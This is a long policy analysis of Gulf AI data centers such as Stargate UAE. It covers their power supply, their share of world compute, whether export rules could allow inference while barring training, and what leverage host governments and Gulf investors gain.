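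Wilkins (2026), in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*, reported a much bleaker and widely repeated finding from Bloomberg that about half of the data centers due to open in the United States in 2026 would be late or never open. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, also from SemiAnalysis, reject the claim and tell analysts to check the filings for each project. Even if Bloomberg was right, about 6 GW of the 12 GW that the NYU researchers estimate was planned for the year would still open on time, which is more than the entire Abu Dhabi campus is meant to have.

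In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* expected power to be the first limit on growth and chip manufacturing the second. By December 2025, Epoch AI researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

Analysts also disagree about how much spare capacity the grid has. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* finds essentially none in the American power sector and concludes that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of generation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* cites a Duke University study that finds room for very large additions. These findings are closer than they look because utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand peaks. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data center that always needs full power from the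 grid therefore needs new plants, but one that can switch to its own generators at the peak may not.

Some developers in Texas have accepted such terms. By May 2026, regulators there had approved two arrangements in which a data center draws power from a neighboring plant and must cut its consumption or switch to backup power when the grid operator tells it to. A site that did this for 100 hours a year would lose about 1 percent of its running time, even without backup power.

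### Texas and Abu Dhabi

Before the war, the Carnegie researchers estimated that a typical project in the UAE would be only two months ahead of one in the United States. Texas is faster than the American average partly because its grid operator connects new power plants before it has finished upgrading the lines, on condition that they shut down when the lines are full. Elsewhere, most plants wait for the upgrades.

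OpenAI has sites in both the United States and the UAE, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Abilene's first phase had power after 13 months, while Stargate UAE's first 200 MW is apparently still not running nearly 19 months after the launch. Epoch AI counted about 300 MW in operation at Abilene in April 2026 and 824 MW late in the year, so OpenAI and its partners added more than twice the capacity of the Emirati first phase in about seven months. Some of the delay in Abu Dhabi is probably due to the war and chip licensing rather than electricity, but developers also have to consider those problems when choosing a site.

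Cheaper power would do little to offset the cost of a delay. Data centers usually buy electricity under private contracts, so the price gap between Abu Dhabi and Texas is hard to observe. If Abu Dhabi charged $30 less per megawatt-hour (MWh), a generous assumption, a 100 MW site running all year would use 876,000 MWh and save about $26 million, or $260 million over ten years. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs an American site of that size about $550 million, so those ten years of savings would be worth about as much as opening six months sooner.

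The same arithmetic explains the rush to buy gas engines, which are less efficient than a large power plant. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid gigawatt of computers costs about $5 billion and that the computers can earn $100 billion a year from customers. The revenue figure looks optimistic, since it assumes high prices and buyers for everything the chips can produce. But even a tenth of that revenue would match the cost of the power plant within six months.

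### What 5 GW would ask of the UAE

Supporters of the Gulf sites rarely ask how much electricity the campus would use relative to its host country. If cooling and power conversion add 18 percent to the 5 GW drawn by its computers, the campus would draw 5.9 GW and use about 52 terawatt-hours (TWh) over a year. That equals 30 percent of the 173 TWh that the UAE consumed in 2025.

The 173 TWh figure comes from the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Its *UAE data centre power demand to double by 2030* gives 173 TWh as the country's total demand in 2025, including about 3 TWh for data centers. The firm's *Digital load, clean grid* calls the same number a projection. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*, a guide for lawyers, repeats it and credits Wood Mackenzie's March 2026 report. The figure in all three sources therefore has one origin, and it is an estimate, not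 a final count. An error of a few percent would hardly change the result.

Whether the planned 5 GW already includes cooling matters more. If it does, the campus would account for a quarter of the country's demand, as Zanon reported. If it does not, and overhead adds 30 percent, which is plausible in a hot climate, the share would be 33 percent.

Wood Mackenzie forecasts that all data centers in the UAE together will use a little over 6 TWh in 2030. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in early 2028. Running continuously at that capacity, it alone would use 9 to 10 TWh a year. Wood Mackenzie's forecast can be right only if most of Stargate UAE is late or idle.

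The UAE would have to build most of the supply. It had 6.8 GW of renewable capacity at the end of 2024 and has raised its 2030 target to 19.8 GW. Its energy minister, Suhail Al Mazrouei, expects total clean capacity, which includes nuclear, to pass 22 GW by 2031 (The National's *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (2025)). Solar panels produce roughly a quarter of their rated output on average, so if the extra 13 GW were all solar, it would generate about 28 TWh a year. That is a little over half of what the full campus would use, with nothing left for growth in the rest of the economy.

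Gas would have to cover much of the remainder. PE Media Network's *UAE studies AI power needs as high gas demand strains energy mix* reports that ADNOC Gas, part of Abu Dhabi's state oil company, says 5 GW of data centers would need about a billion cubic feet of extra gas a day. The government can probably manage this. Fist expected the Gulf states to be good at building their next ten power plants because they had built the last ones quickly, with ample fuel and lighter permitting.

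The same campus would use only a little over 1 percent of the electricity that the United States generates. *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that EPRI expects data centers to use 9 to 17 percent of American generation by 2030. The campus alone would use a larger share than that of the UAE's electricity. Since the United States has far more electricity to start with, the Gulf's advantage is how quickly its governments can approve and build new plants.

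### Does a Gulf site move computing power or add to it?

The supporters' argument about speed holds only while power is scarcer than chips. Suppose chipmakers produce enough AI chips in a year to draw 20 GW. If the United States and other countries can power 22 GW, a gigawatt of capacity in Abu Dhabi would use chips that would have run elsewhere. If they can power only 17 GW, chips needing 3 GW would sit idle or go unsold, and Abu Dhabi's gigawatt would power a third of them.

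These numbers are invented, and nobody publishes real ones that settle the matter, but there is evidence for each year since the boom began.

In 2023 chips were clearly scarcer than power. Microsoft and Meta together took almost half of the H100s Nvidia made, and other buyers had to wait. In 2024 the wait for the best chips was still about six months, but power had begun to run short at some sites. When xAI's first Memphis data center opened that year, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines.

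The argument that power is the constraint is strongest for 2025. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) described an American grid that could not keep up and developers turning to on-site gas. Chips were also scarce, as opponents of the Gulf deals pointed out that May. Chip sales did not slow, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If buyers had been unable to power their chips for long, they would probably have ordered fewer, although some companies buy ahead of need.

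In 2026 the same growth continued while on-site power became more common, so chip production again looks like the limit on total capacity. Power determines how soon a particular site can open, and companies pay heavily to shorten the wait. Epoch's August case study of Anthropic suggests that financing was not the immediate constraint either.

Gulf sites have therefore mostly moved computing power so far rather than added to the world's total, though this is least certain for 2025. A single company can still gain from one. If OpenAI has chips on order but no American site ready for them, a site in Abu Dhabi lets it use them sooner. Whether a site approved in 2025 to open in 2028 will add to the total depends on what is scarce in 2028, which nobody knows yet.

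Moving a site to the Gulf does not remove every power shortage. Brookings notes that on-site plants draw on the same constrained supply of turbines. If the makers of turbines and transformers cannot meet demand, a turbine sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for Texas, just as with chips. Building in the Gulf gets around only shortages of fuel, land or permission, and of these, permission is the most likely to run short in the United States.

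### When voters refuse

Many Americans blame data centers for higher electricity bills, with some reason. PJM, the grid operator for an area from Chicago to New Jersey, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The cost of its annual auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025, although the slow queue for new plants was part of the cause. Brookings reported in August 2026 that several counties have halted new data centers, that bills with support from both parties would do the same across whole states, and that some governors want to tax the electricity data centers use.

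A county's refusal does not push training abroad, because a developer needs only a few willing places. xAI's choice of a site on a state border indicates how hard developers will look for them. A large state's refusal would do more damage. Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026, and it is due to host more on-site generation than any other state. Sites with their own power plants can avoid a pause on grid connections, but they still need air permits, which a hostile state government could delay.

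Many of the Democrats who won in November had promised to restrict data centers, and the Associated Press expects tougher rules even if Trump blocks federal restrictions. Developers who want to avoid these rules by building abroad now also face Trump's threat to tax them.

Congress may make it easier to build data centers in the United States before it passes any restrictions on them. On November 19 the Senate passed a bill with votes from both parties that would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, addressing developers' complaints about delay. It would also address voters' complaints about electricity costs by making data centers pay for the energy they use and for upgrades to the transmission network. Trump praised the bill, which then went to the House. If the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to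 start again.

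## Will the Gulf sites train frontier models, and how much of the world's compute would they hold?

If the United States can power its largest training runs at home, American developers might use the Gulf sites only to run finished models. The partners in Stargate UAE have encouraged that expectation but have never promised it.

### What the partners have said

The partners launched Stargate UAE in May 2025 with a promise of "nation-scale compute, and low latency inferencing" (answering users with little delay), according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), an announcement on the UAE president's official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the site would let every Emirati government agency and business connect its data to the most advanced models. None of the partners mentioned training, either as a plan or as something they had agreed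 not to do. American law also leaves open whether the site can be used for training, since BIS put no restriction on training in its July 2026 rule for the UAE.

OpenAI has found some customers in Abu Dhabi. It signed a series of agreements there in November, including some for public-sector uses of its models, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

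Emirati demand alone would not fill the site, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute that year to serve around a billion users, or about 870 H100s per million people. At that rate, the 253,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expects in the first phase could serve about 290 million people. The UAE has about 11 million residents, so each would have to use about 26 times as much compute as OpenAI's average user did in 2025. Companies that run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) all day might make up part of the difference. To use the rest, OpenAI will need customers across Africa and Asia, or other work for the chips.

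### Where inference becomes research

Developers also use the same machines for plenty of other work, such as reinforcement learning. Many copies of a model attempt tasks, software grades the attempts, and a separate group of chips calculates how to adjust the weights. The developer then sends the new weights to all the copies, and the cycle repeats.

Only the adjustment step needs a large group of tightly linked chips. The attempts can happen on another continent, because they are mostly text. If 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi each produced 1,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes a token, they would send 3.2 gigabits a second to Texas, a small load for a modern undersea cable. Sending back 2 terabytes of new weights over a 100-gigabit line would take under three minutes. The real traffic would include more than the text, but it would have to be many times larger to strain the connection. A Gulf site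 could therefore contribute a large part of a frontier model's training while every adjustment to the weights took place in the United States.

Synthetic data is even simpler. A model writes worked solutions, code or conversations, the developer filters out the bad ones, and a later model trains on the rest. A trillion tokens take up about 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, so it hardly matters where a model wrote them.

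Research agents make it even harder to separate training from inference. A lab can have copies of its best model write code, run experiments and analyze the results. Running the agents is inference, but the experiments they start may be small training runs. This is a reason to class research inference with training, as Brookings does.

Half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and development. Epoch estimated that most of the company's 2024 research compute went to experiments and less to final training runs. If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total compute. A rule barring only final runs from the Gulf would then let OpenAI do more than three-quarters of its computing there.

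Estimates conflict on how the whole industry divides its computing between training and inference. The International Energy Agency concluded in 2026 that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", because reasoning models and agents use more computation per task. The consultancy McKinsey projected in December 2025 that inference would overtake training only from 2027. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI judged the trend unclear, since more demand for AI could also lead labs to train larger models. Brookings compares the three estimates and adds that reliable figures over time are hard to obtain.

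The IEA and OpenAI figures conflict less than they appear to, because the IEA describes the whole world's computing and OpenAI describes only its own. Epoch AI estimated that about 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million of them. Much of the rest presumably runs finished models for search, advertising and cloud customers. The IEA can therefore be right about the world while OpenAI spends half its compute on research. OpenAI's own split is the better guide for a site where OpenAI is the main user.

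### What the first 200 MW could train

The first phase would be large enough to train a frontier model of 2025. Silicon UK reported TrendForce's estimate that 200 MW would power about 1,400 servers, each with 72 Nvidia GB300 chips. The rest is arithmetic:

1. At 140 kilowatts each, 1,400 servers draw 196 MW and hold 100,800 chips.
2. Each chip performs about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training.
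3. In practice a training run gets perhaps a third of that speed, so the cluster performs about 8.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.
4. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster would need about 6 million seconds, or roughly 70 days.

The speed per chip agrees with Epoch's separate projection for the site, which works out to about 5 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, or 5 × 10^15 per chip. The chips run half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

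The one-third utilization is the weakest assumption. At one-half the run would take 46 days, and at one-fifth it would take 115. All of these durations are practical. Developers have also improved their training methods since Grok 4, so the same computation would probably produce a better model today.

The same cluster could repeat the training of Falcon 180B, Abu Dhabi's most ambitious model of 2023, in about 13 hours. Even the 35,000 GB300s that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025 could match Grok 4's training computation in about 200 days. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) places that sale at the core of Washington's "Compute Diplomacy".

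That doesn't mean G42 could produce Grok 4. A final run needs engineers who have worked at that scale, and it comes after many experiments, which at OpenAI used more compute than the final runs. G42 could skip some experiments by copying published methods, and much more of the work by starting from an open Chinese or American model. The 70-day figure is close to a real schedule for OpenAI, which already has the engineers and the results of its experiments, but it is a lower limit for G42.

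### How far the frontier has moved

A site that opens in late 2026 will have to train models much larger than those of 2025 to match the frontier. Epoch finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. If that trend continues, the largest training run seventeen months after Grok 4 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, with a range of 3.5 to 6.3 × 10^27. The first phase would need nearly two years to complete a run of that size.

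Nobody outside the labs knows whether the trend has held. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's capabilities index in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but developers now seldom publish how much computation they used to train a model. A run of that size is at least possible on existing machines. Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s by Epoch AI's count, could finish it in about four months.

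Today, Stargate UAE's first phase would have about a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2 and a quarter of the capacity of OpenAI's own site at Abilene. It would have been the world's largest data center for a while in spring 2025. Epoch AI found that the largest data center had 200,000 H100 equivalents in February 2025 and 300,000 that June, and that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

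Epoch expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in early 2028, with about 2 million H100 equivalents. That would be enough to finish a 5 × 10^27 FLOP run in under three months, and it would make the site the largest AI data center in the world if it existed now. But if the compute at the world's largest site keeps doubling every seven months, the largest will have close to 6 million by then. Stargate UAE would again open well behind the frontier, though ahead of almost every cluster outside the United States.

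Even the 2028 date rests on assumptions. Epoch's latest satellite image of the site is from November 2025. Its analysts assume that construction of eight more 100 MW halls began soon afterward, with some delays between them, and that each would take about a year and a half to build, as they expected of the first two.

The larger campus was to cover ten square miles in one place (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Splitting it into smaller sites, as most of Reuters' sources expect, would make pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, even harder, because links between cities are much slower than links within a building. Developers can work around this by having the sites exchange adjustments less often, though this makes training somewhat less efficient. The split would do little to hinder serving customers or making reinforcement learning attempts.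 Iran's missiles may therefore have pushed the Gulf toward inference more than any American rule has.

For these reasons, OpenAI will probably do its largest pretraining runs at Abilene and its other American sites, and use Abu Dhabi to serve customers and do some research, though it could decide otherwise without the US government's approval.

### The Gulf's share of the world's compute

Most of the alarming figures for the Gulf's share of the world's compute use the wrong world total. Epoch AI estimates that the world had 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, assuming that chips start work about three months after they are sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total is about 42 million now and will be about 108 million at the start of 2028.

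Epoch AI's site data provide another check on the present total. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the sites it tracks hold 44 percent of the world's AI compute. By November those sites could draw 15.7 GW, which implies about 36 GW worldwide. If all of it matched the five largest sites, at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, the world would have about 39 million. Epoch added 13 sites between the two dates, which would lower the estimate a little, but the two methods still roughly agree.

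| Case | Gulf capacity | World total | Gulf share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating in December 2026 | At most 175,000 H100 equivalents at G42 and Humain, plus American companies' chips | 42 million | Probably under 1 percent |
| Under construction: 200 MW in Abu Dhabi and 100 MW at Neom | 380,000 | 42 million | 0.9 percent |
| Under construction: the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi and 100 MW at Neom, in 2028 | 2.1 million | 108 million | 2 percent |
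| Everything planned for about 2030 | 7.5 GW | 100 to 140 GW | 5 to 8 percent |

The operating case is the hardest to estimate. Stargate UAE contributes nothing yet. The table's figure of 175,000 is a ceiling because it assumes that G42 and Humain have bought and installed every chip that Commerce authorized in November 2025. American cloud companies also run AI chips in the region but do not publish how many. Even if they had another 175,000, the total would be less than 1 percent of the world's compute. These chips may partly overlap with the ones for sites under construction, so adding the rows could count some chips twice.

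The planned case totals about 7.5 GW: the UAE's 5 GW campus, the 1.9 GW that Humain wants by 2030 and the roughly 600 MW that Qatar's 300,000 chips would draw. It measures capacity in power because nobody knows how fast the chips of 2030 will be. The upper end of the world total is 140 GW, based on the Institute for Progress's forecast of 130 GW of growth from a base of 10 GW, and the lower end assumes slower growth. The Gulf's share would fall within Soliman's forecast of 5 to 10 percent of the world's AI chips only if the three governments build everything on time. The UAE has given no date for finishing its campus, and most of the campus has no announced tenant.

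Measuring compute by arithmetic speed slightly understates the share of inference capacity the Gulf would hold. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because running agents depends more on memory and the links between chips, which have improved most in newer chips. Almost all the Gulf's chips would be new. However, Epoch's *AI chip sales* counts only the largest chip designers, so the true world total is somewhat higher and the Gulf's share somewhat lower.

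About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent. If the Gulf held 2 percent, it would have one of the larger shares in that group, though still a small share of the world total.

### What became of the 2025 estimates

Much larger figures shaped the original argument. In May 2025 Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the American policy research institute RAND, estimated that 5 GW could power about 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. His estimate still looks right, since he allowed 2 kilowatts per chip, as TrendForce does. Those chips would provide as much compute as about 6 million H100s, equal to nearly 40 percent of all the AI compute running in the world at the end of 2025.

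The campus would hold about 15 percent of the world's compute today, and that share will keep falling while the campus remains unbuilt. When the world's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a site that opens a year late with the chips its owners first planned loses more than 60 percent of its share. Owners who wait can buy faster chips, which recovers some of the loss. Heim's estimate was a sound account of what the agreement allowed, but it was misleading when read as a forecast.

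Reports at the time also described a preliminary deal under which the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year from 2025, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies, as Silicon UK noted. If deliveries had begun then, the UAE could now have up to a million of these chips, equal to about 2.5 million H100s and 6 percent of the world's compute. Most of them could not have been installed, because even the first phase, with room for about 100,000, was not ready. BIS no longer limits how many chips approved companies can import, so the number will depend on construction, power and the companies' own plans.

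Some later rankings are less reliable. A 2025 chart on Voronoi, a website for data graphics, put the UAE second in the world, with more than 23 million H100 equivalents on about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to match 120 H100s, while a GB300 matches about two and a half. The chart also put the United States at 39.6 million, or nearly half of the world's compute, which implies a world total five times Epoch's figure for the end of that year. The chart probably includes planned sites as if they already existed.

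The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data to chart planned AI clusters through 2030. It left out China for lack of information and included smaller undated projects in the 2030 total. These choices are reasonable for showing what developers have announced, but a Gulf share calculated from the chart would be too high, because the Gulf announces its plans early and publicly and China mostly does not.

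### Could Washington allow inference and forbid training?

American companies, at least, could probably be held to a rule against pretraining frontier models in the Gulf. A pretraining run occupies most of a large cluster for months, many employees know about it, and the company answers to American courts. OpenAI would also give up little, because it has bigger sites in the United States.

Extending the rule to reinforcement learning, synthetic data and research agents would be much harder, since research and customer inference look the same from outside. Epoch finds that AI data centers use on average only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, partly because chips sit idle, and operators would be constantly tempted to use those chips for research. If OpenAI used a tenth of the first phase for research for a year, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, half the compute used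 to train Grok 4.

The Diffusion Rule already had this problem. It allowed fine-tuning that used up to a quarter of a model's original training computation, and for a model the size of Grok 4, the first phase could use up that allowance in 17 days.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that Washington could use American data center operators to keep records and enforce rules, because a government has authority over its own companies abroad. They catalogued 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them, or 48 percent by value. These shares are rough, since they stopped collecting data before the Gulf deals and could identify no operator for projects worth 36 percent of the total.

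Stargate UAE only partly fits the idea of American operators monitoring what their customers run. Oracle could keep records of what OpenAI runs, but OpenAI is also an operator there, so it would partly be monitoring itself. Humain and QAI will run sites with no American operator. BIS could still attach conditions to the licenses Humain needs for its chips, but the Saudi company would then be reporting on itself.

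A limit on hardware might be easier to check than a limit on use, but the type of chip no longer separates training from inference, because GB300s can do both. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a 2024 study that used this distinction to divide countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference only, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

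Serving customers and pretraining still need different connections between chips. Serving a request takes one server or a few, while pretraining needs thousands of servers linked at high speed. If BIS let a Gulf site link no more than 1,000 chips in this way, the site could serve customers almost normally, but a group that size would need about 19 years to repeat Grok 4's training. Adding the missing links later would take a lot of equipment, which suppliers and an American operator would probably notice. The limit would not restrict reinforcement learning attempts, and companies would dislike it because they want to be able to move chips between jobs.

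Neither kind of limit protects the weights of the models that a Gulf site serves. An inference-only limit mainly addresses the fear that a host government could seize a site able to train the next frontier model. It would be easiest to impose before the builders install the network, which they probably haven't done for most of the planned gigawatt. BIS could ask G42 to accept the limit when its approval comes up for renewal in April 2027. OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no end date, so BIS would have to change its rule to impose the limit on them.

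## Does hosting give Gulf governments leverage over Washington and the AI companies?

A site with 1 or 2 percent of the world's compute can still hold a large part of one company's. The host government has leverage if it can use the site to make that company or Washington do something it would otherwise refuse. A Gulf government could also gain leverage by becoming good enough at AI to manage without American partners, or by investing in the AI companies and in the president's family business. Such investment doesn't require a data center in the Gulf.

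### How hard a site is to replace

Brookings warns that if large parts of American AI come to depend on foreign data centers, host governments could exploit that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and that the cost of relocating would make it hard to undo. That cost depends on how much of its computing a company has at the site, how long it would take to replace the site, and whether the company can remove its chips.

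Chips are easier to move than buildings. Brookings notes that a chip like the H100 is small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's plate-sized chips are much harder to steal. A server with 72 GB300s weighs more than a tonne, but freight companies can ship it. Moving chips out of a host country depends more on who owns them, whether the host would let them leave, and whether the company has an empty hall with power for them elsewhere. If G42 owns the chips in Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI believes, OpenAI could not move them elsewhere.

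Suppose a company loses access to a Gulf site overnight. It needs six months to ship its chips home and reinstall them, or 18 months to buy new chips and open another site if it can't recover the old ones. Both periods are guesses, but OpenAI's first phase at Abilene had power after 13 months, so 18 is not extreme. The table shows how much computing the company loses in the meantime, measured in days of its normal total computing.

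| Share of the company's compute at the site | Company recovers its chips | Company loses its chips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9 days | 27 days |
| 25 percent | 46 days | 137 days |

Losing 25 percent of its compute would hurt a company more than five times as much as losing 5 percent, because a company gives up its least valuable work first. A company that used half its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, could absorb a 5 percent loss by cutting research by a tenth, and its customers would not notice. To absorb a 25 percent loss, it would have to halve its research for six to eighteen months while its rivals continued theirs. It would then probably press Washington to give the host what it wanted.

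OpenAI's position is between the two cases. If its computing power has grown 2.6-fold this year, like the world's, it has about 4.4 million H100 equivalents, and the first phase of Stargate UAE would be about 6 percent of that. On the same assumption, the full gigawatt would be about 15 percent in early 2028. It would be about 10 percent if compared by power with the 9 GW that Epoch projects for OpenAI's American Stargate sites by 2029. These figures assume that OpenAI uses the whole cluster. The Diffusion Rule's ceiling of 7 percent in any one non-partner country was close to the mild case.

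Who would lose more from a closure depends partly on who paid for the site. The economist Raymond Vernon described a pattern in mining and oil that he called the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company can demand good terms before it invests, but once it has paid for a mine, the host government can rewrite them. Stargate UAE seems to reverse the roles. If G42 pays for the chips and OpenAI rents them, a falling-out would leave G42 with a very expensive site that has lost its main user. Vernon's pattern fits Qatar better if the American companies that operate data centers there also own them.

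Large cloud companies can also move work to another data center when they lose one. Jesse Marks told EnterpriseAM that Amazon's cloud division does this with relative ease. A government that runs public services on its own machines may have nowhere else to run them.

Closing one company's site would frighten the others on BIS's list, so a host is more likely to apply small pressures. It could raise the price of electricity, delay the permit for the next hall or ask its tenant to favor a local partner. The tenant would lose less by conceding each time than by fighting, and outsiders might never hear of the concessions. Such pressure could work even on a company with only 5 percent of its compute at the site.

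### Oil and Taiwan's chip plants

CSIS compares compute to oil partly because both require huge investments that bind companies and governments together, and both have military and civilian uses. It calls the likely result "asymmetric interdependence", in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on Washington for technology. CSIS published this before the strikes of March 2026, and its assumption that the Gulf is becoming indispensable looks weaker now that American developers have found so much electricity at home.

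The comparison with oil also fails because the supply of compute grows much faster. The world's compute is growing about 8 percent a month. If Gulf sites holding 2 percent of it closed, new chips elsewhere would make up the loss in about eight days, and even an 8 percent loss would take only about a month to replace. Oil supply usually grows by a percent or two a year, which helps explain why the Arab embargo of 1973 roughly quadrupled the price within months. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think losing a single-digit share of compute could do real damage. Given how fast compute grows, this is more convincing for individual companies than for the world, since a company that lost its site would still have to outbid others for the new chips. Replacing lost compute would also take longer if growth slowed sharply.

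Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Brookings calls its position a useful but imperfect analogy for the Gulf's. Brookings doubts that data centers will ever be as concentrated in one place. Data centers are also much quicker to replace than chip plants. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and did not begin mass production there until late 2024. Taiwan's own engineers know how to run its plants, whereas American tenants bring most of the frontier AI expertise to Abu Dhabi.

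Brookings expects that concentrating hard-to-replace training clusters abroad could lead the United States to make new commitments to defend them. Gulf governments would welcome that protection, and hosting could win it for them without their making any threats.

### What the hosts gain for themselves

A host country has less to lose in a dispute with an American AI company if it can do without that company's business. G42 can now import chips without a published limit, and the chips it owns would keep working if OpenAI left.

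Running a large site also teaches engineers how to power and cool it, connect the chips and replace the ones that fail. Few people outside the United States and China have done this at such a scale. But the tenant's researchers decide which data to use, which experiments to run and what to do when training goes wrong, and they can do so from San Francisco without explaining their decisions to the host.

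A developer with access to a strong model can also train a weaker one on its answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competitors, but a customer in any country could break that rule, so hosting does little to make distillation easier unless someone copies the weights.

Gulf laboratories' own models are the best evidence of their ability. In January 2026, Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think V2, which has 70 billion weights. The university trained the underlying model itself this time, instead of starting from Alibaba's Qwen. If it used about 12 trillion tokens, which is typical for a model of this size, the training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the compute used for Grok 4, and a thousandth of what the largest run would use now if compute for the largest runs has kept growing fivefold a year. On these estimates,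 the model is more than four years behind the frontier in training compute.

The gap in ability is much smaller, because training methods have improved and laboratories learn from one another's publications. The university compared its underlying model with Alibaba's open models of 2025, which trailed the best American ones. In January, the university's model was therefore probably a year or somewhat more behind the best American models. Developers tend to choose flattering comparisons, and the frontier has moved quickly since.

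A shortage of chips does not fully explain the lag. The 35,000 GB300s that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025 could repeat that training in about two days. The university may not have had access to them, but it probably also lacked the engineers and trial runs that a frontier model needs, which take longer to acquire than chips. If Emirati models still trail by a year well after G42 gets its new chips, opponents will have a weaker case that the chips offer a short path to frontier capability.

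Open models would still give the UAE a fallback if OpenAI withdrew. They would be good enough for many government services, though probably not for leading scientific or military work.

### Gulf money in the AI companies

Little is public about the size of MGX's stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI or the rights that come with them. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board, so a minority investor has no formal way to take control. Humain said in February 2026 that it had put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company, and that its holding had become shares in SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls.

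Anthropic has disclosed more because it has gone public. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, at an offering price of $83, according to *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table* (Negi, 2026). The company's October 26 filing, however, does not show how much Gulf investors own. EnterpriseAM found that none holds 5 percent, the level at which Anthropic would have had to name them, and that the filing mentions the Gulf only in the rules on where banks may market the shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, an investor could own almost $75 billion of Anthropic without being named.

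Judging by the funding rounds, the real stakes appear to be much smaller. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined more than a dozen other firms in a $13 billion round in September 2025 that valued Anthropic at $183 billion, according to Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025). The investors in that round bought about 7 percent of the company in total, so Qatar's share was probably 1 percent or less. MGX was one of several co-leaders of a $30 billion round in February 2026.

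Anthropic's share classes give outside investors little formal power:

- **The founders** jointly hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.
- **Class A shareholders**, including the public, share the other 49.9 percent, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains from the amended prospectus. A fund with 5 percent of the Class A shares would have about 2.5 percent of the votes.
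- **An independent trust** elects most of the board.
- **Class N shareholders**, mostly strategic partners, cannot vote except where the law requires it. These shares generally become Class A when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

Once most of the founders are gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies have used to slow hostile takeovers, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes.

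Investors without votes can still have influence if a company expects to need their money again. Amodei raised this problem in the message to staff that leaked in July 2025. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He also wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He wanted purely financial investment, which he considered less dangerous than building data centers in the region. But he conceded that the implicit promise of money in later rounds would give investors some soft power, and said Anthropic should hold firm if they asked for more.

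Gulf governments' leverage depends on how easily others could replace them. Suppose a company is selling $30 billion of shares, as Anthropic did in February, and a Gulf fund drops out. If the company has to cut its share price by 5 percent to attract other buyers, it gives away about $1.5 billion in extra shares. It would have no financial reason to offer the fund a concession that cost more than that.

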